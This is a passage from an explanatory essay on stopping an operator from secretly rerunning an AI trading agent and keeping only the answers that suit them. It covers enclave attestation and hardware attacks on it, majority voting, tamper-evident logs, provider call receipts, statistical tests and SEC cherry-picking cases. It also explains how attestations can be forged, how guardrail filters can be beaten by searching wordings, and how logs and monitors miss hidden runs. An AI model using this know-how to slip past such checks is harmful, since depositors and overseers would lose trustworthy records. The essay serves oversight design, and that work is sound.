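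These are small tests of one model. But the researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, found reports of related problems in all of them, and concluded that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. They propose recording each irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare the new request with the record and either return the old reply or block the request until somebody explicitly approves a new branch. They haven't implemented this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deceived.

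The fund's problem is easier because it knows in advance that each slot allows one order. Ordinary code can build the identifier from the slot's date, so the language model doesn't have to write it. The exchange or smart contract can then refuse a second order for the same Monday, however the agent words it.

### Inputs, timing and the network

The operator still controls the enclave's network connection. Encryption stops the operator from changing the prices the enclave fetches, but they can block the connection until the prices suit them. The enclave therefore needs the price source's own timestamp, and it should reject prices from outside the slot's window. It also shouldn't take the time from the operator's machine, because the operator could deliberately set that clock wrong.

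Encrypted traffic can also reveal something about the decision. If the enclave contacts the exchange only when it wants to trade, the operator can tell a trade from a hold without decrypting anything, and can block the trade by unplugging the network cable. Sending the exchange a message of the same length every week, whatever the decision, would hide the difference. The operator could still block a message, but without knowing which decision it contained.

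If the model runs at a provider, the draft also leaves the enclave. If the account that pays for the calls lets its owner read past requests, the operator mustn't own it. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) treat outside services and storage in general as beyond the enclave's protection, and freshness as a separate goal that attestation evidence doesn't automatically meet. They conclude that the individual parts look mature enough for some targeted uses, but that no established framework combines them for a complete agent.

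### When the hardware itself fails

All of this depends on the enclave keeping its secrets from a person who may own the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed several attacks that use a small device placed between a server's memory and its main board. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the latest of them, TEE.fail, defeats the newest protections of all three major chip makers. The attack requires control of the operating system as well as physical access to the server. An outside hacker would struggle to get both, but an operator with a server in their own office already has them.

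*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the equipment costs about $1,000 and that the attackers could extract signing keys and forge attestations that passed standard verification. Intel and AMD both regard such physical attacks as outside what their products protect against. An operator who could forge an attestation wouldn't need to select outputs, because they could write the decision themselves.

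Software attacks also exist. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in guarded data centres are much harder to attack physically. The fund should therefore use a machine in such a data centre, but the depositors also need evidence that it did. According to the forum post, an attestation from an Intel-based virtual machine in Google's cloud shows that the processor is genuine, but carries no signature from Google confirming its location. Amazon signs the attestations for its own enclaves, so they show that the program ran at Amazon, but the depositors then have to trust Amazon.

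Adding more machines makes a forged result easier to detect but increases the risk of a leak. If three companies run the same seeded decision in their enclaves, one honest company is enough to expose a forgery. Each company also holds the draft before the trade, so a leak at any of them would let somebody trade ahead.

### What the attested code does

Even a perfect attestation proves only which program ran. Jin and colleagues designed their attestation to show that an agent's replies had passed through a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe or false statements, and they warn against advertising it as proof of safety. In their tests, a widely used filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can look for wordings that get past it. If each wording had an independent 46% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 84% of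 the time, and the developer could release it with a valid attestation.

Their measurement also leaves out the agent itself. It covers only the filter and its surrounding code, and the developer loads the agent afterwards as private data. This protects the developer's trade secrets, but a fund with this arrangement could replace its prompt at any time without changing the measurement. The depositors would need the enclave to measure the prompt, the model and the sampling settings as well.

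They would also need somebody to read the code for ways it helps the operator. TEE_HEE's program openly contained an instruction to print its passwords after a week. A fund's program could print every draft to a log, accept a second request for the same slot or let the operator supply the seed, and its attestation would still be valid.

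## What limits the harm when hidden runs remain possible?

Suppose the fund uses a closed model whose provider accepts no seeds and issues no proofs, and the operator runs the connecting code on an ordinary server. The operator can then rerun the agent as often as they like. The depositors can still make each extra run less useful and more likely to be discovered.

### Less randomness

The fund could require greedy decoding (temperature zero), although rounding differences can still change the answer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared greedy outputs from various API services with those of local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and found no exact matches over 100 queries. An operator who can switch between services may therefore have a choice of answers even if each service always gives the same answer, so the fund has to name one service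 in advance.

Greedy decoding also doesn't stop inputs from changing between runs. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists changes in outside services and in the agent's own computing environment, along with sampling, as reasons an agent's run can't be faithfully repeated. Mudasiru's tool records every network reply during a run and can play the recording back, which worked in all 250 tests. Depositors could then examine the published run closely, but the operator would still choose which recording to publish.

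### Majority votes

The fund could instead run the agent five times in every slot and follow the majority. If each run recommends selling with probability $p$, at least three of the five do so with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

At $p=0.1$ this probability is 0.0086. An operator who repeats the whole vote until it favours a sale needs 117 votes on average, or 584 runs, compared with 10 runs without voting.

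| Chance of "sell" per run | Chance that the vote says "sell" | Average runs needed without voting | Average runs needed with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 20 | 4,317 |
| 10% | 0.86% | 10 | 584 |
| 30% | 16% | 3.3 | 31 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 10 |

Voting gives no protection when the agent is evenly divided over a sale, because a vote then favours the sale as often as a single run does. The operator needs two votes on average to get that result, or ten runs, which cost $2 at 20 cents each.

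These figures assume that the operator has to keep or discard all five runs together. If the operator can discard runs individually, they only need three sales, which takes about 30 runs at a 10% chance, and two of the other answers. Something therefore has to tie the runs together, such as a single request to the provider that returns all five answers.

Even then, the search can be profitable. In the earlier example, the operator stood to make $8,000 from a purchase that the agent recommended in 5% of runs. With a vote of five, the search would cost $863 on average. Making it unprofitable would take a vote of nine, which raises the average cost to about $54,000.

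Voting also changes what the agent does. If the chance of a sale is 10% every week, a fund that follows single runs sells about five times a year, while one that follows the majority vote of five runs sells about once every two years. This is an improvement if the rare sales were mistakes, but a loss if they were good insights. If the runs are independent, voting raises the accuracy of an agent that is right 60% of the time to 68%, but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 40% of the time to 32%. Runs of the same model tend to share mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

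A fund that can trade in small amounts could instead run the agent 100 times and sell a share of its holding equal to the share of runs that recommended selling. If the agent is evenly divided, the fund sells about half. An operator who repeats the set ten times and keeps the one with the most sell recommendations would sell about 58% on average, so selection has much less effect than it would on an all-or-nothing decision. Each set costs $20, and the method doesn't work for decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to approve a loan.

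### Records of what ran

Numbered decision slots make a withheld decision visible as a gap, but the fund's rules must also penalise the gap. The operator could lose that week's fee, and anyone who tests the fund's record could count each missing decision as one that suited the operator. The rules should also state in advance how many runs and retries each slot allows. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists seed tuning, selective retries and selective reporting among the choices that let researchers steer an experiment towards the result they want. Preregistration limits those choices in the same way, because researchers publish their plan before they run the study.

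An append-only log stops the operator from rewriting the record afterwards. In a simple version, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. *Right to History* (2026) follows the model of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can get a short proof that a log contains a certain entry, and another that nobody has changed the log's earlier entries. The paper cites a log of 80 million events with proofs of only 3 kilobytes.

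However, a log protects only what somebody writes in it. If the operator never enters the nine discarded runs, the chain stays intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents such a log for agents, guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder and explicitly doesn't aim for completeness. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) borrows a distinction from auditing between showing that recorded events happened and showing that every event was recorded. Zhao proves, under an explicit model, that nobody can support a claim about all of an agent's actions without an independent record that covers them.

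Comparing several independent, incomplete logs can sometimes give an estimate of how many actions they all missed. Suppose one log contains 60 actions, another contains 50, and 30 appear in both. The second log caught half of the first log's actions, so its 50 are probably about half of the total, which would be 100. The two logs together contain 80 different actions, so about 20 are probably missing from both. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a more elaborate version of this method on a live system whose logs lost records when parts of it crashed. Theodoro excluded 23 runs because of problems with the recordings. In the remaining 277, the 95% range contained the true number 269 times.

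This method would probably fail for the fund. It relied on a record of the final state of the agent's environment, and a discarded verdict leaves no trace there. Without that record, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The method also fails when loss depends on what the agent did. In one simulation, the success rate fell to 18.7% when the loss rate was a fifth higher for actions that the final state doesn't show. A dishonest operator would make the loss much more selective by hiding exactly the runs they disliked.

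Theodoro points out that estimates are unnecessary if a single trusted counter numbers every action, because the last number is the total. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, puts counters at points an agent must pass through, including each call to the model. A missing entry then leaves a gap in the numbers, but only on monitored channels. The fund's operator controls their own server and can set up a second copy of the agent without a counter, so the counter has to be outside that server.

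### The provider's call count

For a closed model, the provider is best placed to record runs, because every run passes through its servers and it already counts usage for billing. It could sign a receipt for each call containing the account, the model version, the time, a running number, and hashes of the request and reply. After the slot closes, it would sign the final number. If the fund's account made calls 412 to 419 that Monday and the operator published only 412 to 415, the depositors would know four were missing.

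An agent may make several calls for one decision, so the depositors have to compare the receipts with the declared procedure. The hashes help because each request in a normal run should contain the earlier replies, while a second run would start again from the original prompt.

Under Zhao's rules, one authenticated exception contradicts a claim, so an unexplained second run on the receipts would disprove the claim that the agent ran once. Receipts showing only one run wouldn't prove the claim, because the operator could have used another account or gone through a reseller. The provider could search every account for the fund's prompt, but the operator can change the prompt's hash by adding a blank line, so the provider would have to compare the texts themselves.

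That would mean searching other customers' private requests on the depositors' behalf. Even simple receipts reveal when the fund is active and how its agent works, and a hash can reveal a prompt that is easy to guess. A signed total for each slot would reveal less but give depositors less to check.

The depositors also have to trust the provider to count honestly. The provider earns money from every hidden run, and it sees the fund's decisions early enough to trade on them. Still, it is usually a separate company with no stake in the fund's trades, and signing false receipts for one customer would risk its reputation with many others. If the fund uses an open model, the operator can make hidden runs on any suitable computer, so no provider has a complete count.

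### Testing the released decisions

Without call records, depositors can look for signs of selection in the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of selling in each of 20 slots and sells in eight of them. With an honest operator, it would sell twice on average, and the chance of eight or more sales would be about one in 2,400. Eight sales would therefore be strong evidence of a problem, though the cause could be a changed prompt or a poor estimate of the 10% rather than selection.

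To estimate that chance, somebody has to rerun the declared agent on each slot's saved input. At 20 cents a run, 200 runs for each of the 20 slots would cost $800 and estimate each probability to within about four percentage points.

Suppose the depositors investigate whenever they see at least seven sales in 20 slots. The next table shows how likely they are to investigate if the operator forces sales in some slots and leaves the rest alone.

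| Slots in which the operator forces a sale | Chance of seven or more sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 100% |

An operator who waits for one very valuable week therefore escapes more than 99% of the time. They could also hide frequent manipulation by suppressing sales in weeks when they have nothing at stake, which would keep the total close to two. Depositors could notice this only by comparing the sales with the operator's private holdings.

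Researchers have developed more sensitive tests of which model an API is serving. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one API reply to each prompt, which is all that the depositors get. The researchers generate 100 replies to the same prompt with their own copy of the model, score all the replies, and find where the API's reply ranks. If the API serves the same model, the ranks over 100 prompts, scaled from 0 to 1, should be spread evenly.

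Their score measures how typical the words are for the model, so it would probably miss the fund's seventh answer. The depositors could instead rank each decision by how much it favours the operator, for example by the size of the recommended purchase. If the operator always picked the best of ten runs, the average rank would be 0.91 instead of 0.5, and 20 such decisions would clearly stand out. Using the method this way is untested and requires knowing what the operator wants. Zhu and colleagues' method also requires a local copy of the model, and they haven't tested it against somebody who knows how it works.

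Occasional cheating weakens these tests too. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a compressed model with replies from the original. When only 20% came from the compressed version, a standard text comparison flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but the provider must disclose them, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

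Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, show that a basic identity check is now cheap. They ask a model to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Five questions, each asked 50 times, reliably distinguished most pairs among 16 recent models. For the four models they priced, a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus a one-time set of 5,000 requests to a trusted source. Changed settings can trigger a false alarm. The fund's operator would pass this check and any other test for a swapped model.

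### Cherry-picked trades

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has dealt for years with a similar practice, also called cherry-picking. An investment adviser trades through a pooled account, waits to see which trades do well, and assigns the good ones to favoured accounts. As with the fund's ten answers, every trade is real, and the clients don't see the adviser choose.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) against Ken Leech, former co-chief investment officer of Western Asset, alleges that from January 2021 to October 2023 he traded throughout the day and usually assigned the trades to portfolios in the afternoon, after the exchange had set its daily prices. His favoured portfolios received more than $600 million in first-day gains, while the others received more than $600 million in first-day losses. The SEC put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion.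 The favoured portfolios gained in 34 consecutive months, which would happen about once in 17 billion attempts if each month were a coin flip.

The complaint also compares these results with those of trades that Leech couldn't assign freely. One broker generally sent his trades to the favoured portfolios by default, and those trades showed no bias towards first-day gains. After Western Asset removed his access to the disfavoured portfolios, the favoured ones roughly broke even on first-day results. The fund's depositors could make a similar comparison by having an independent company run the agent in randomly chosen slots. If the agent sold much more often when the usual operator ran it, the depositors would have good reason to investigate.

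On 6 October 2026, the SEC (2026) asked the court to approve a settlement in which Leech would pay $3 million without admitting the allegations. He had pleaded guilty in June to obstruction of justice over false testimony to the SEC. Western Asset had already settled for $100 million.

Smaller cases have used similar evidence. Romero (2026), in *SEC charges Caris Investment Partners in alleged cherry-picking scheme*, reports that 95.8% of the trades an adviser assigned to himself were profitable, compared with 14.9% of those he assigned to clients. According to the complaint, a broker asked the adviser for evidence that he had recorded the assignments before he knew the outcomes, and the adviser said he had none. No court has ruled on these allegations. In an earlier case against another adviser, Welhouse, SEC staff ran a simulation a million times and concluded that luck couldn't explain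 his profits.

Unlike the fund's depositors, the SEC can obtain the adviser's personal trading records, and it often has far more decisions to analyse. Leech placed dozens of trades a day for almost three years, so even a modest bias would become obvious, while the fund makes only 52 decisions a year. The complaint describes cherry-picking as "virtually impossible for clients to detect on their own".

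### Caps, delays, bonds and conflicts of interest

If depositors can't reliably detect selection, they can limit the operator's profit from it by capping the size of the agent's orders. In the earlier example, the fund's $150,000 order raised a token's price by about 10%, and the operator made $8,000. If the price effect is proportional to order size, a cap of $15,000 would reduce the operator's profit to about $800. The fund's loss would fall from $7,100 to about $75, because it would buy fewer tokens and overpay less for each. The cap would also stop the fund from making a large purchase quickly when the agent had a good reason for one.

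A delay between the decision and the trade gives depositors time to check the evidence or withdraw their money. But they must see the decision to object to it, and anyone who sees it can trade first. Delays therefore suit payments and loans better than purchases of thinly traded tokens.

The operator could also post a bond, which they would lose if the depositors found misconduct. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the bond must be. Suppose the operator forfeits it whenever the agent sells seven or more times in 20 slots. Forcing one sale raises the risk of forfeiture by only 0.6 percentage points. If the sale is worth $8,000 and would otherwise have had a 10% chance of happening, the bond would have to be about $1.2 million to deter the operator. An honest operator would lose an average of about $2,800 every 20 slots through bad luck. If provider receipts exposed half of all hidden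 runs, a bond of about $14,400 would be enough.

The fund could address the operator's motive with conflict-of-interest rules that forbid the operator to own anything the agent can trade, or at least to trade it for some time before and after each slot. The SEC alleges that Leech moved millions of dollars of his deferred compensation into the favoured portfolios as he stepped up the scheme, a kind of transfer such rules should catch. They are harder to enforce in cryptocurrency markets, where an operator can hold tokens in an anonymous wallet.

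Somebody also has to enforce these rules. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Fines Adviser $100 Million for Failing to Detect Alleged Cherry Picking* (2026) explains that the SEC faulted Western Asset less for the trades than for failing to police them and enforce its own written policies. The risk of such a penalty gives a company a reason to check its staff. The fund's depositors would benefit from the same pressure if an identifiable company were liable for what its operator did.

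### What current rules cover

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The article doesn't mention rerunning a system or require an operator to show that no other run took place, and a trading fund's agent may not even count as high-risk. Zhao also found that recent drafts from American and international standards bodies describe what to record but don't specify which records would prove a particular claim.

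*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and rejected plans. This advice is not legally binding, and the rejected plans are those the agent discards during a run, whereas the fund's operator discards whole runs.

American securities law covers secret selection more directly, although the provisions used against Leech prohibit fraud in general terms and don't mention AI agents. The SEC argued that his method was deceptive partly because he assigned trades using a criterion he hadn't disclosed. An adviser who tells clients that "the AI decides" and then secretly chooses among its answers seems open to the same argument. But the Leech and Caris cases concern the assignment of completed trades, so they don't establish how a court would treat discarded model runs. Some of the provisions also apply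 only to investment advisers, so fewer would cover an operator who isn't legally one.
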